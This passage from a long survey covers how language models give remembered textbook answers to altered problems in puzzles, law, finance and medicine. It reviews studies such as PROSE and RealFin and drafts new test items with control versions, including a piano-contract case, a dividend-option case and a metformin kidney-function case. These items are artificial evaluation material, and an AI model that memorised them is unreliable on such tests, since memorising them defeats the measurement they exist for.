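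To check whether the models were correcting what they took to be typos, the team told them that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. The average loss shrank only to 47 points, so assumed typos probably explain a small part of the failures, unless the models also disregarded the assurance. Among the best-known reasoning models, the instruction helped o1 most (from 30% to 41%) and DeepSeek-R1 hardly at all (from 23% to 26%). It also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the unaltered problems from 82% to 44%, and some models began to quibble, for example by questioning the definition of "fair" when asked whether a game was fair.

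The altered set includes 32 problems with no solution, such as finding the odd ball with an inaccurate balance. Without help, every model got less than 15% of these right. Excluding them would raise o1's overall score by only four points, to 34% on the remaining 126 problems.

Models that solved more of the original text problems also tended to solve more of the altered ones (correlation 0.72). This fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' claim that stronger models are more easily trapped. But the results on 57 further pairs based on pictures, mostly famous optical illusions, fit it better. GPT-4.5 and o1 solved about 90% of the originals and under 20% of the altered versions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 63% to 38%. The OpenAI models were much more likely to begin by naming the illusion. They then gave the usual explanation, even when the question had changed from how a row of shaded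 diamonds looks as a whole to how each diamond looks.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

The two reasoning models in Bedi and colleagues' study lost the fewest points when the right option was removed. That advantage disappears on altered puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 lost 9 points in that study but 64 on the Chinese problems. When only the options change, the textbook reasoning is still right, so a model that works through it will detect that its conclusion is missing from the list. In an altered puzzle, working through the textbook reasoning at length leads the model to the wrong answer.

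Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, looked at this directly by comparing models with and without long reasoning. Their 80 altered puzzles are variations on ten classics. One is Fibonacci's problem of how fast a pair of rabbits multiplies, with the rabbits now "permanently infertile", so the number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and returned to the Fibonacci sequence. The fairest comparisons are between two modes of the same model, in percent of attempts that were correct:

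| Model | Long reasoning off | Long reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73 | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 66 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65 | 38 |

Long reasoning hurt three of the four models and made no difference to Gemini. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, it barely changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on altered problems (27% without, 25% with), so the harm isn't general either. On the hard versions in MATH-Perturb, which take more work to solve than the originals, reasoning models kept more of their score than other models did. My guess is that long reasoning helps when an edit makes a problem harder and is useless or worse when an edit makes it easier, though no study here tests both kinds of edit on the same set of problems.

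Jang and colleagues also tried to rule out misreading as the cause of the errors by having a language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer took the changed condition into account. With long reasoning on, Qwen3-32B did so in 96% of its attempts at the puzzles, but got only 38% of those right. With long reasoning off, it did so in 84% of attempts and got 74% of those right.

Some of these failures may be less serious than they look. The edits left several puzzles with more than one plausible answer, so Jang and colleagues added instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution". A model that gives a correct but longer solution then fails, which is a milder error than getting the number of rabbits wrong.

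To see whether the reasoning drifted toward the original problem, Jang and colleagues converted each paragraph of it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with two reference solutions, one for the original problem and one for the altered one. Their contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy held up until the ratio reached about 40%, then dropped sharply, and in wrong answers the ratio grew as the reasoning went on. The ratio could be useful for calculations, where a remembered method seldom produces the remembered answer. But it is rough, because the two problems share most of their wording, and a paragraph that restates the question may be closer to either solution.

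Jang and colleagues also altered 34 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning after about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its score on the altered problems rose from 30% to 51%, but its score on the originals fell from 73% to 29%. A user who doesn't know which kind of problem is coming would get fewer correct answers with this limit, unless altered problems were more than twice as common as ordinary ones.

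## Legal hypotheticals with changed facts

Law teachers have long had students give the standard result in an invented dispute, then changed one fact and asked again. These hypotheticals should make good test material, because lawyers largely agree on the answers to the best-known ones.

### The mailbox rule with one sentence changed

On Monday, Ana writes to Ben and offers to sell him her piano for $2,000. Her letter ends, "This offer is open until Friday." Ben posts his acceptance on Wednesday, but it doesn't arrive until the following Monday. On Saturday, Ana sells the piano to someone else. Did she have a contract with Ben?

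The casebook answer is yes. Under the mailbox rule, an acceptance binds both sides when the sender posts it, even if it arrives late, so the contract began on Wednesday and Ana broke it on Saturday.

In the altered case, Ana's letter ends, "I must receive your acceptance by Friday." The mailbox rule is a default, and the person who makes the offer can set it aside by saying so. Ben's letter arrived three days late, so there was no contract and Ana could sell to someone else.

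The letter has to arrive late for the new rule to change the answer. If it had arrived on Thursday, there would be a contract in both versions and only its date would differ.

The textbook answer is that Ben accepted on Wednesday, so Ana is in breach. A model could also quote the new sentence and still apply the rule, reasoning that Ben met the Friday deadline because his acceptance took effect on Wednesday. The correct answer is that Ana's demand to receive the letter displaces the rule, so the date of posting no longer matters.

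A model might also decide that there is no contract because Ana had already sold the piano. That reasoning is wrong, since a sale to someone else doesn't undo an acceptance that has taken effect. But it gives the right result in the altered case, so only the control case exposes the error.

The harmless version could end, "You must post your acceptance by Friday." The deadline is the same but the contract still stands, so a model that answers "no contract" may give that answer whenever a deadline sounds strict.

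Another edit could have Ben pay Ana $50 to keep the offer open until Friday, which would create an option contract. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, acceptance of an option takes effect only when it arrives, so Ben is too late again. The mailbox rule protects people from a withdrawal while their letter is in the post, and Ben doesn't need that protection because Ana can't withdraw an offer he has paid her to keep open.

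This edit has a weakness similar to that of the appendix stump example. In 1974, the California Supreme Court held that a notice exercising an option takes effect on posting, so the casebook result still holds there. The question would have to name a state that follows the *Restatement*. The exception is also less widely known than the mailbox rule, so the sentence stating Ana's requirement about receiving the letter is the better test.

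### What the existing legal studies cover

None of the studies below measures how often models give the casebook result when a well-known hypothetical is altered, so none provides a trap rate for cases like Ana and Ben's. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) mentions an experiment in which law professors graded ChatGPT's final exams blind alongside their students' and gave it low but passing marks. Exam marks can't show whether a model would notice a changed fact unless the exam also contains an altered version of the question.

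The study closest to this subject may be FACET, a 2026 working paper by Jambula that changes the facts of American tort cases (claims for injuries and other civil wrongs). According to *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026), models in that study revised their account of which factors mattered when the changed factor was moderately standard, but not when it was highly standard. One would expect this if the most familiar factors act as defaults. But the finding concerns which factors a model identifies as important, and a model can identify the wrong factor and still reach the right verdict.

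### Criminal cases in which the charge should fail

In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of criminal cases from Chinese judgments covering 261 charges. The model reads the facts and a charge, and decides whether the facts establish the charge. In the original case they do, but the altered case contains one change that defeats the charge. The change removes an element of the offence in 36% of the pairs and makes the act lawful, such as through self-defence, in 18%. In the rest, it excuses the defendant, such as because of mental incapacity.

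The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the edits under set rules. If a defendant committed several thefts, the edit had to excuse all of them. In a self-defence case, the attack had to be under way when the defendant acted. The text could not contain phrases such as "not guilty". Two criminal-law students then reviewed each of 12,564 candidate pairs, and a law professor settled their disagreements. The team discarded 1,086 pairs.

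The reviewers found this harder than the 91% retention rate suggests. They disagreed on 1,492 pairs, more than they discarded, so when one reviewer wanted to drop a pair, the other usually wanted to keep it. Some doubtful pairs probably remain, but even if all the disputed pairs were flawed, they would be too few to explain the results.

In 624 of 1,147 development pairs, Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, found the charge established in both versions. The test allows only two answers, so every such error repeats the original verdict. The trap rate is therefore at least 54%, and higher if the model failed any controls. A second small model, GLM-4-9B-Base, made the same error in 518 of 1,150 test pairs (45%), as calculated from the paper's percentages.

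These rates may not be evidence of remembered answers, because a model that always convicted would have a trap rate of 100% without remembering anything. To test for this, Wang and colleagues reduced each of 1,150 cases to a single sentence saying that the defendant was accused of the charge. Qwen still found the charge established in 93.8% of them, compared with 97.7% when it had the full facts. The single sentence gave the model no case to recognise, so a general lean towards guilt is the likelier explanation. Texts about criminal cases presumably report far more convictions than acquittals, which could explain the lean.

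The altered facts often changed the model's verdict. It convicted in only about half of the cases where a fact cleared the defendant, compared with nearly every case where there was an accusation but no evidence.

Another result suggests a general lean toward conviction. Qwen convicts when its score for a case is above zero. Wang and colleagues subtracted the same small amount from every score, which corrected 85% of the wrong convictions in altered cases and overturned 17.5% of the correct convictions in the originals. Altered cases therefore mostly had lower scores than originals, and much of the error came from a threshold that was too low. For GLM, the same adjustment corrected 68% and overturned 24%, so the lean explains less of its error.

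The table shows how often Qwen found the charge established, in percent, before and after three attempts to correct it.

| Version of the model | Accusation only | Some of the facts | All of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.8 | 94.8 | 97.7 |
| Same amount subtracted from every score | 0.2 | 34.8 | 69.4 |
| Trained on the pairs | 100.0 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| PROSE | 10.3 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

The third row shows that training can reduce the error on new pairs but increase it on cases from other collections. After training on 9,181 pairs, Qwen corrected 96% of its wrong convictions on new pairs and kept every matching correct conviction. But when the team took cases from two other collections and removed evidence that the charge needed, the trained model still found the charge established in 94% and 97% of them, up from 85% and 63% before training.

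The trained model may have learned to recognise the edits. For mental incapacity, the instructions required the altered text to mention a forensic psychiatric evaluation. A model can learn that this phrase means "not established" without learning to weigh evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect this kind of shortcut.

The researchers also use the name PROSE for their own method, which makes a small change to the model's weights, calculated from how the model's internal state differs between the two members of pairs, and limits the effect on verdicts that were already right. On the test pairs, it corrected 85% of Qwen's wrong convictions and kept 91% of the matching correct ones. Both verdicts were right in 76% of pairs. Unlike the trained model, the edited model also became much less likely to convict on an accusation alone.

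The pairs include no case with a harmless edit, so models may get some altered cases right by reacting to the edit itself rather than to the changed fact. Older legal models could be very sensitive to such edits. In an example from *Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), Legal-BERT reversed its prediction after a character substitution that left the meaning essentially intact.

Both models tested in PROSE are small, were not trained as assistants, and gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a leading 2026 model would answer when it can reason first.

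### Statutes that nobody could have remembered

The lean towards guilt resembles an earlier result from Blair-Stanek and colleagues. They generated statutes out of nonsense words, so that the model could not answer from memory, and asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable publicly available model, whether a given subsection applied to a person.

In one made-up statute, section 1001(a) says that a "rolang" is any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse". Subsection (b) defines "soultratessly", and subsection (c) defines "parkinse", which includes any "portle". When asked whether subsection (b) applies to Alexis, who is a portle, GPT-3 answered that it did, although subsection (c) is the one that covers portles.

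On the simplest statutes, GPT-3 was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It made 2,272 errors in 9,000 runs. In 2,204 of them, it said that a provision applied when it did not, and in 61 it made the opposite mistake.

GPT-3 rarely erred when the answer was "yes", but on the half of the questions where the answer was "no", its error rate was about 43% for the simplest of these statutes. If someone had used those statutes to build pairs, each with a control case to which the subsection applies and an altered case to which it does not, GPT-3's trap rate would therefore also have been about 43%. A tester who saw that figure for real statutes might well blame memorised law.

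Legal tests therefore need some pairs in which the altered facts change the correct answer from "yes" to "no", and others in which they change it from "no" to "yes". A model that leans towards "yes" would have a high trap rate only on the first kind, while a model that falls back on the textbook answer would have a high trap rate on both.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, and its weakness was easy to reduce even when it was current. With two solved examples in the prompt, its score rose to 100% on the simplest statutes but reached only 81% on the most complex ones in that experiment.

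Memory probably played a part when the researchers asked about the real US tax code. Without the text, GPT-3 wrote that section 152(d)(2)(A) covers brothers and sisters. That paragraph covers children and their descendants, and the next one covers siblings. Blair-Stanek and colleagues knew of no way to measure how much such faulty memories affected its answers, so they invented statutes. Another test would be to give a model the real section with one word changed and see whether it applies the altered text or the version it learned.

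### Changing the law and keeping the facts

Sadhu and colleagues kept the facts of a case fixed and changed the legal authority that the model had to apply. In their example, prison staff have read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The model first decides whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. They tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion weights, mostly on 30 cases for each comparison.

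The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, as the prompt had told them to. Their verdicts changed much less consistently when the authority changed:

- in 0% to 22% of cases on CaseHOLD, a set of questions about US precedents
- in 30% to 77% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court
- in 43% to 50% of cases on ContractNLI, a set of questions about confidentiality agreements

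The CaseHOLD figure is the most striking, but it has the least to do with remembered answers. In those questions, the model reads an excerpt from a US decision and picks the right statement of a holding from five options. The researchers replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and left everything else alone. This edit doesn't change the right option, so the models should have kept their answers, and they mostly did. Sadhu and colleagues concede that the name may have been redundant.

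In the other sets, the verdict should change only in some cases, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. In ContractNLI, for example, the model decides whether an agreement contains a particular obligation, and the right answer differed between the two obligations in 12 of the 30 cases. A perfect model would therefore have changed its verdict in 40% of cases, slightly less often than any of the tested models did.

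In the 12 cases where the verdict should have changed, the six models changed it 50% to 67% of the time. Each model therefore kept the same verdict in four to six of these cases, and one of its two verdicts had to be wrong each time. In the other 18 cases, where the verdict should have stayed the same, the published percentages imply that each model changed it roughly five to nine times. This pattern looks more like inconsistency than attachment to one answer. The samples are also small. For a model that changed its verdict in 6 of 12 cases, the 95% interval for the rate of change is 25% to 75%.

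Sadhu and colleagues measured part of this inconsistency by rewording the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning. Five of the models changed their verdicts in 14% to 23% of cases.

Despite its headline numbers, the study supports only the narrower claim that a model can name the right legal authority and still reach a verdict that doesn't fit it. None of these individual cases has a textbook answer, so a model that gives the same verdict twice may just tend to find violations, as Qwen tended to find guilt.

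### Which differences from a precedent matter

When a precedent goes against a client, a lawyer tries to distinguish it by finding a difference between the precedent and the client's case that justifies a different outcome. Doing this well requires judging which differences are decisive, and an altered hypothetical tests the same skill.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) broke the task into three steps. It used American trade-secret law, in which a company sues somebody for taking confidential information. Each case is a list of four standard facts, called factors, that each favour one side. A computer program generated the cases and worked out the right answers from fixed rules. Each model received 253 pairs of cases per step.

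1. The model lists the distinctions, meaning the factors that make the precedent a weaker guide to the current case.
2. For one distinction, it decides whether a lawyer could emphasise it and whether the other side could play it down.
3. It lists all the significant distinctions, which are those that one side can emphasise and the other cannot play down.

Suppose a company won the earlier case partly because its staff had signed confidentiality agreements, and the company in the new case has none. This distinguishes the cases. But if the new company kept its documents locked away, it can argue that it protected its secrets in another way. The missing agreements then matter much less.

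Every model scored 100% on the first step. On the second, the five reasoning models scored between 65% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92% (GPT-5). On the third, they scored between 11% and 34% (a reasoning version of Qwen3).

Part of the sharp drop on the third step comes from the scoring, because an answer counts only if the whole list is right. Suppose a pair has four distinctions, as in one example the paper discusses, and a model judges each independently. Qwen3 was right about 79% of single distinctions, so it would get all four right 38% of the time, close to its actual 34%. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 72%, more than twice its actual score, so the scoring can't fully explain its result.

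These results can't show that models fall back on remembered answers, because no textbook contains randomly generated cases. They do suggest that models may make some errors on altered cases because they see the new fact but misjudge its importance. The perfect scores on the first step only weakly support this, because the models received neat lists of factors, whereas the decisive fact in a real judgment may be one clause in a long paragraph. Writing arguments from precedent is closer to what lawyers do. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues describe an automated way to check such arguments, including whether the model has invented facts.

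The paper's title refers to the finding that models wrote more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. On the second step, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, since models probably take longer on harder questions and get them wrong more often. A comparison of two versions of Qwen3 is more informative. The reasoning version scored 79% on the second step and 34% on the third, while the version without reasoning training scored 30% and 0%. Long reasoning often led models back to the original solution on puzzles that an edit had made trivial, but it helped a great deal on these tasks, which have no original solution to return to.

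## Finance and accounting problems with changed conditions

Many results in finance textbooks hold only under stated conditions, so adding one sentence to a standard problem can reverse its answer. A well-known example is the rule about when to exercise an American call, an option to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike) on any day until the option expires.

### An option on the day before a dividend

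Textbooks teach that nobody should exercise an American call early if the share pays no dividend. Suppose the share stands at 100, the strike is 60, one month remains and interest is 5% a year. Exercising today yields 100 − 60 = 40. The argument for waiting has three steps:

1. Keep the call and put 59.75 in the bank, which grows to 60 in a month.
2. If the share then stands above 60, buy it with the 60. If it stands below 60, keep the money, which is worth more than the share.
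3. Either way, the call and the 59.75 end up worth at least as much as the share. They must therefore be worth at least 100 today, so the call is worth at least 40.25.

Waiting beats exercising by at least 25 cents, which is a month's interest on the strike.

In the altered case, a dividend of 8 is due tomorrow. The first two steps still work, but the third fails. Someone who owns the share today ends the month with the share and the 8, while someone who holds a call gets no dividend. The call and the 59.75 now only have to match a share without its dividend, which is worth about 92, so the call is worth about 32.25 if the holder waits. The right answer is to exercise today.

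The question doesn't give the share's volatility, and options are worth more when the share is more volatile. But under the standard pricing formula, waiting would be the better choice only if volatility were above about 235% a year, far higher than that of ordinary shares.

The size of the dividend matters more. *Discrete dividends after maturity adjust the stock and strike prices* (2026) gives the exact condition in a standard pricing model. Early exercise is never optimal if

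D ≤ K(1 − e^(−r(T−t))),

where D is the dividend, K the strike, r the interest rate and T − t the time from the dividend to expiry. In this case the limit is about 24 cents. A dividend of 20 cents therefore makes a good harmless version.

The harmless version may even be the harder test. *Introduction to Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs) for Finance* (2015) gives the dividend exception right after the rule, so a model may have learned "exercise before a dividend" as a second textbook answer. A model that exercises to collect a 20-cent dividend has repeated the exception without checking that it applies.

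The case should say that the share goes ex-dividend tomorrow, rather than that a dividend is "due tomorrow". The ex-dividend date, from which buyers of the share no longer receive the dividend, usually falls before the payment. If that date has passed, the share price would already reflect the dividend, and waiting would be right. The question should also offer only two choices, exercising today or holding to expiry. Otherwise a model could recommend selling the call, which is defensible because a buyer could exercise it at once and so should pay about 40.

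A tester who asks for the value of waiting should treat 40.25, the value without the dividend, as the remembered answer. The case is also realistic. Cosma, Galluccio and colleagues (2016), in *Early exercise decision in American options with dividends, stochastic volatility and jumps*, analysed a large database of calls on Dow Jones shares that investors had failed to exercise when they should have.

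### Changing the numbers and changing the method

No published study seems to report a trap rate for finance or accounting problems like this one. Several tests edit finance problems, but some change only the numbers. *FinChain* (2025) fills templates for calculations such as compound interest and loan repayments with different amounts, rates and periods. *LPDS* (2026) searched for the versions of these templates that models find hardest, and every model it tested made more errors on them than on randomly chosen versions. Because the logic of each problem stayed the same, these errors show how well a model handles awkward numbers, not whether it notices that a method no longer applies.

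Changing a number in a problem can also change the method needed to solve it, as when the dividend goes from 20 cents to 8. Testers should therefore sort edits as MATH-Perturb does, by whether the original method still works.

Irrelevant additions also cause errors in economics. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. The passage, typically 37 words long, lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and accuracy fell about as much for reasoning models as for the others. The altered option problem should therefore be tested alongside a version whose added text doesn't change the answer.

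### RealFin: exam questions with a premise removed

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RealFin*, removed premises from standard questions. They collected 1,178 practice questions, in English for the CFA exam (for investment analysts) and in Chinese for the CPA exam (for accountants). They then wrote 842 revised questions, each missing at least one premise of four kinds:

- the economic background, such as the interest-rate regime
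- the rule that links the inputs to the answer, such as the depreciation method
- a contractual limit, such as a loan covenant
- the governing standard, such as international or US accounting rules

Two annotators with finance backgrounds edited the questions separately, then checked that each other's versions still made sense but no longer had a unique answer. The team tested five general models, five models trained for finance and five reasoning models.

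The researchers scored the revised questions against the original answers. "Accuracy" on these questions is therefore how often a model gave the standard answer, even though they had changed the questions so that this answer no longer followed. In a third version, they replaced the standard answer with "none of the above". The table shows results for eight of the models, in percent.

| Model | English: original | English: premise removed | English: "none" correct | Chinese: original | Chinese: premise removed | Chinese: "none" correct |
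|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-mini | 81 | 89 | 68 | 81 | 68 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 88 | 72 | 73 | 85 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 90 | 70 | 69 | 80 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74 | 86 | 57 | 81 | 80 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 78 | 89 | 60 | 76 | 92 | 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 79 | 73 | 80 | 75 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77 | 73 | 67 | 79 | 78 | 73 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78 | 89 | 89 | 11 | 85 | 85 |

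These models gave the standard answer to 73% to 90% of the revised English questions. But the five general models scored 8 to 13 points higher on those questions than on the originals, and a model that merely fell back on the standard answer should do about as well on both. Either the team revised the easier questions or the editing made them easier, so the figures are less alarming than they would be if the test worked as designed.

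The published examples suggest that many revised questions still have a right answer. One asks which structural feature a partnership needs for pass-through taxation. The correct answer in the key, that only the individual partners pay tax, follows from the meaning of the term. A Chinese example asks which fact is needed to calculate a certain consumption tax, so a model that names the missing fact has answered correctly.

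In other pairs, the two questions are not really comparable. In one original, a bond's yield will fall by 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point), and the model has to choose the correct statement about the bond's return. The revised version omits the 25 and asks for the size of the fall, so the model has to guess a number that no textbook would supply.

On the original Chinese questions, the seven models that Dai and colleagues reached through online services scored 69% to 81%, while the seven that they ran on their own hardware scored 3% to 14%. A fault in the set-up seems a more likely cause of the low scores than the conceptual weakness they propose, since GPT-OSS-120B then scored 85% on the revised questions. Their claim that missing premises mislead models more in Chinese is based mostly on a fall in GPT-5.1-mini's score from 81% to 68%, but that model's score rose in each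 of the five Chinese subjects, and three of the other four general models improved overall.

The drop when "none of the above" became the correct answer is open to the same doubts as the medical version of that test. The revised questions also had no option for saying that something was missing, and the prompt required a letter as the answer.

The team also checked how often eight open models named the missing premise in their explanations. Fin-R1, a small finance model, did so in 42% of the English questions. GPT-OSS-120B chose "none" in 89% but named the missing premise in only 21%. It may have picked "none" as a safe option, or some questions may still have been answerable, in which case "none" was correct because the right option was gone and there was no missing premise to name. GPT-OSS-120B's scores with and without the "none" option are identical to two decimal places in both languages,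 so the paper may report one run twice.

RealFin therefore can't tell us how often models fall back on textbook answers in finance.

### Problems that should not produce a number

In *VerifiQuant*, Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026) built a smaller test with more clearly defined flaws. They altered ordinary finance calculations in four ways to make 80 problems, 20 of each kind, for which a single unqualified number would be wrong. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a few relevant formulas and had it write a program to calculate each answer, first without and then with a list of possible flaws in the prompt. The table shows how often the model gave a number anyway.

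| Edit | Formulas only | Formulas and list of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a needed input | 10% | 0% |
| Set an input outside its allowed range | 90% | 30% |
| Leave a convention open | 95% | 80% |
| Ask for something out of scope | 0% | 0% |
| All 80 problems | 49% | 28% |

The model detected missing inputs, but it hardly ever detected that a convention had been left open, such as whether payments fall at the start or end of a period. It presumably used the usual textbook convention. Even with the list of flaws in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, still gave a number in 22% of the problems, and open conventions accounted for nearly all of the remaining gap between it and the researchers' own system.

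Readers may disagree about whether that is an error. An analyst who assumed that a loan rate entered as "6" meant 6% would usually be right, but should state the assumption. Similarly, in one problem with an out-of-range input, the edit set a share's previous price to $2.50, and the program reported a weekly gain of 6,500%. The arithmetic was correct, but a careful analyst would have questioned the price. In these cases, the programs relied on unstated assumptions and unchecked inputs, and only some of the assumptions were textbook defaults.

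The researchers based the flaws on checks built into their own system, which gave a number for only 10% of the problems. They acknowledge that the test doesn't estimate how often such problems occur in practice. Their system also answered only 84% of ordinary questions, while the model that had only the formulas answered 99%.

Five people with finance training then labeled 80 newly written queries without seeing any system's output. They judged that 46 called for something other than a number. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a number for 10 of those 46 on its own, and for 26 when it was given retrieved formulas and had to write a program. A retrieved formula may act as a cue, much as a textbook case does, though having to write a program could also explain the difference.

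### Changing the rulebook

In accounting questions, the simplest way to change the correct answer is often to change which standard applies. Suppose a company bought goods for 100 and wrote them down to 70 at the end of last year, and their value has since recovered to 90. The company now reports them at 90 under international standards, but at 70 under US rules, which treat the write-down as permanent. Changing the standard named in the question therefore changes the answer, whereas deleting it, as in RealFin, leaves no definite answer to score.

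The closest published test uses Islamic finance. *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) contains 304 questions, each with one right answer under Islamic rules, another under conventional Western rules, and a plausible wrong answer for each framework. For example, when a borrower pays late, Islamic standards call for a penalty paid to charity, while US consumer-lending rules allow late fees and interest. Without any hint about the user, 11 of the 12 models mostly chose Western answers, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the Islamic framework 84% of the time.

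When the user asked for an option that complied with Islamic law, the Western answers became wrong. The large open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 14B, chose an Islamic answer 97% of the time, so they almost never fell back on the Western default. But 57% to 66% of their Islamic answers were wrong, whereas choosing at random between the two Islamic options would have produced a wrong answer half of the time. The leading models in the study switched from Western to Islamic answers without a comparable loss of accuracy.

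The two open models' errors came from insufficient knowledge of the new rule. They would have scored nearly full marks on a test that checked only whether they abandoned the default.

### Hints from unaltered questions

Other finance tests use unaltered questions, but models' errors on them sometimes look like remembered methods. In the clearest example, from microeconomics, *STEER-ME* (2025) asked models for Hicksian demand, the cheapest combination of goods that gives a consumer a set level of satisfaction. Instead, models often solved for the more familiar Marshallian demand, the best way to spend a fixed budget. The researchers could identify this mistake only when a model solved the Marshallian problem correctly, so they may have undercounted it.

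*FinanceReasoning* (2025), the source of the problems in VerifiQuant, lists four common errors, including using a formula that doesn't fit the stated conditions. It attributes this error to inexperience in financial reasoning, though habit could also explain it.

*Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) tested whether models could calculate financial ratios from company statements. When the formulas were withheld, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one group of questions fell from 73% to 18%. Models used simplified calculations, such as taking a year-end balance instead of the average for the year. The paper concludes that the models haven't memorised the standard formulas. But the simplified versions are common in introductory teaching, so the models may have remembered those instead. The group of questions may also be very small, since 8 and 2 correct answers out of 11 would give the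 same percentages.

*Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models had trouble applying accounting rules correctly when several constraints interacted. Exceptions to a rule often create such interactions, but many ordinary problems involve them too.

Existing exam questions could help testers find good cases to alter. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), 17 models answered 10,198 questions from the CFA exam and the FRM exam for risk managers. All 17 got the same 188 questions wrong, and on hard questions they chose the same wrong options far more often than chance would predict. The models may share a gap in knowledge, or some answer keys may be wrong. But if the popular wrong option is the right answer to a simpler, more familiar version of the question, a tester can write that version and use it as the control case.

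## Missed exceptions, carve-outs and contraindications

A tester who alters a textbook case adds a fact that makes the usual answer wrong. Professionals also meet such facts in unaltered cases, because most of their rules have exceptions. Doctors call a condition that makes a treatment dangerous a contraindication, and lawyers call an exception in a contract or statute a carve-out. A model that overlooks one gives the answer for the ordinary case, which is the same error as giving a remembered answer to an altered case.

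### Exceptions to exceptions

The treatment of syphilis has three layers of rules:

1. Penicillin is the standard treatment.
2. A patient with a severe penicillin allergy usually gets a different antibiotic, doxycycline.
3. A pregnant patient with the same allergy gets penicillin after all. A hospital first desensitises her with small, rising doses, because no other drug reliably protects the fetus.

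Each new fact reverses the answer, so finding one exception isn't enough. A model that stops at the allergy recommends the wrong drug for the pregnant patient, even though it uses more of the facts than a model that stops at the diagnosis.

When two general rules conflict, logicians usually apply the one about the narrower group. If birds fly and penguins don't, then Tweety the penguin doesn't fly. This method doesn't work when neither group contains the other. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) gives an example from the logic literature in which Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon was both. The two rules don't determine whether Nixon was a pacifist, so a professional case with the same structure makes a poor test question.

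Kirkpatrick and Sterken gave 28 models, none newer than 2024, yes-or-no questions about 20 such patterns. On the 15 least controversial patterns, the two best models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 96% or more. When the premises stated that Tweety doesn't fly, the 28 models declined, 87% of the time on average, to conclude that he flies. Most models could therefore handle an exception when a short puzzle stated it.

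The models did much worse when asked whether a general statement holds without exception. "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" don't strictly imply that Chuck is cute, and the models got questions of this type right only 25% of the time. They were right 75% of the time when the premise was "All cats are cute", which does imply the conclusion. They answered "yes" about three times in four to both types, so they may have read "cats" as "all cats", or they may tend to say "yes", as Kirkpatrick and Sterken point out. This experiment is weak evidence that models would miss the exceptions to a treatment rule by reading it as covering every patient.

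### A patient who should not get the usual drug

Metformin is a common first drug for type 2 diabetes. The kidneys clear it from the blood, so when they work poorly it can build up and contribute to lactic acidosis, a rare and often fatal excess of acid. Doctors use the eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter, which is around 90 or more in healthy young adults. The US label contraindicates metformin below 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45.

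Suppose a 65-year-old woman has newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, her eGFR has stayed at 22 for a year, and she must start metformin, linagliptin, glyburide or exenatide. The textbook answer is metformin, but the right answer is linagliptin, which leaves the body mostly without passing through the kidneys. Glyburide and exenatide are risky for her.

No tester has edited this case, so it has no control. The tester can make one by running the edit backwards and raising the eGFR to 85. Two further values show whether the model applies the limit correctly or reacts to any sign of kidney trouble:

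| eGFR | New patient | Patient who already takes metformin |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | Start metformin | Continue |
| 58 | Start metformin | Continue |
| 38 | Choose another drug | Weigh benefit against risk, often at a lower dose |
| 22 | Choose another drug | Stop |

The patient with an eGFR of 58 is the harmless version of the case. At 38, the answer depends on whether she already takes the drug, so the case has to say whether she does. It also has to say that her eGFR is stable, because the estimate is unreliable while kidney function is changing quickly.

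A harder version replaces the eGFR with the blood test result used to calculate it, a creatinine of 2.4 mg/dL. For a 65-year-old woman, the standard formula gives an eGFR of about 22. *RxSafeBench* (2025) tested models on 2,443 simulated consultations, half about contraindications and half about drug interactions, and found that they struggled most when the risk was implied rather than stated. A tester should use both versions, because a model that fails only the harder one may be failing to convert creatinine to eGFR rather than missing the exception.

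### Not knowing an exception and not using it

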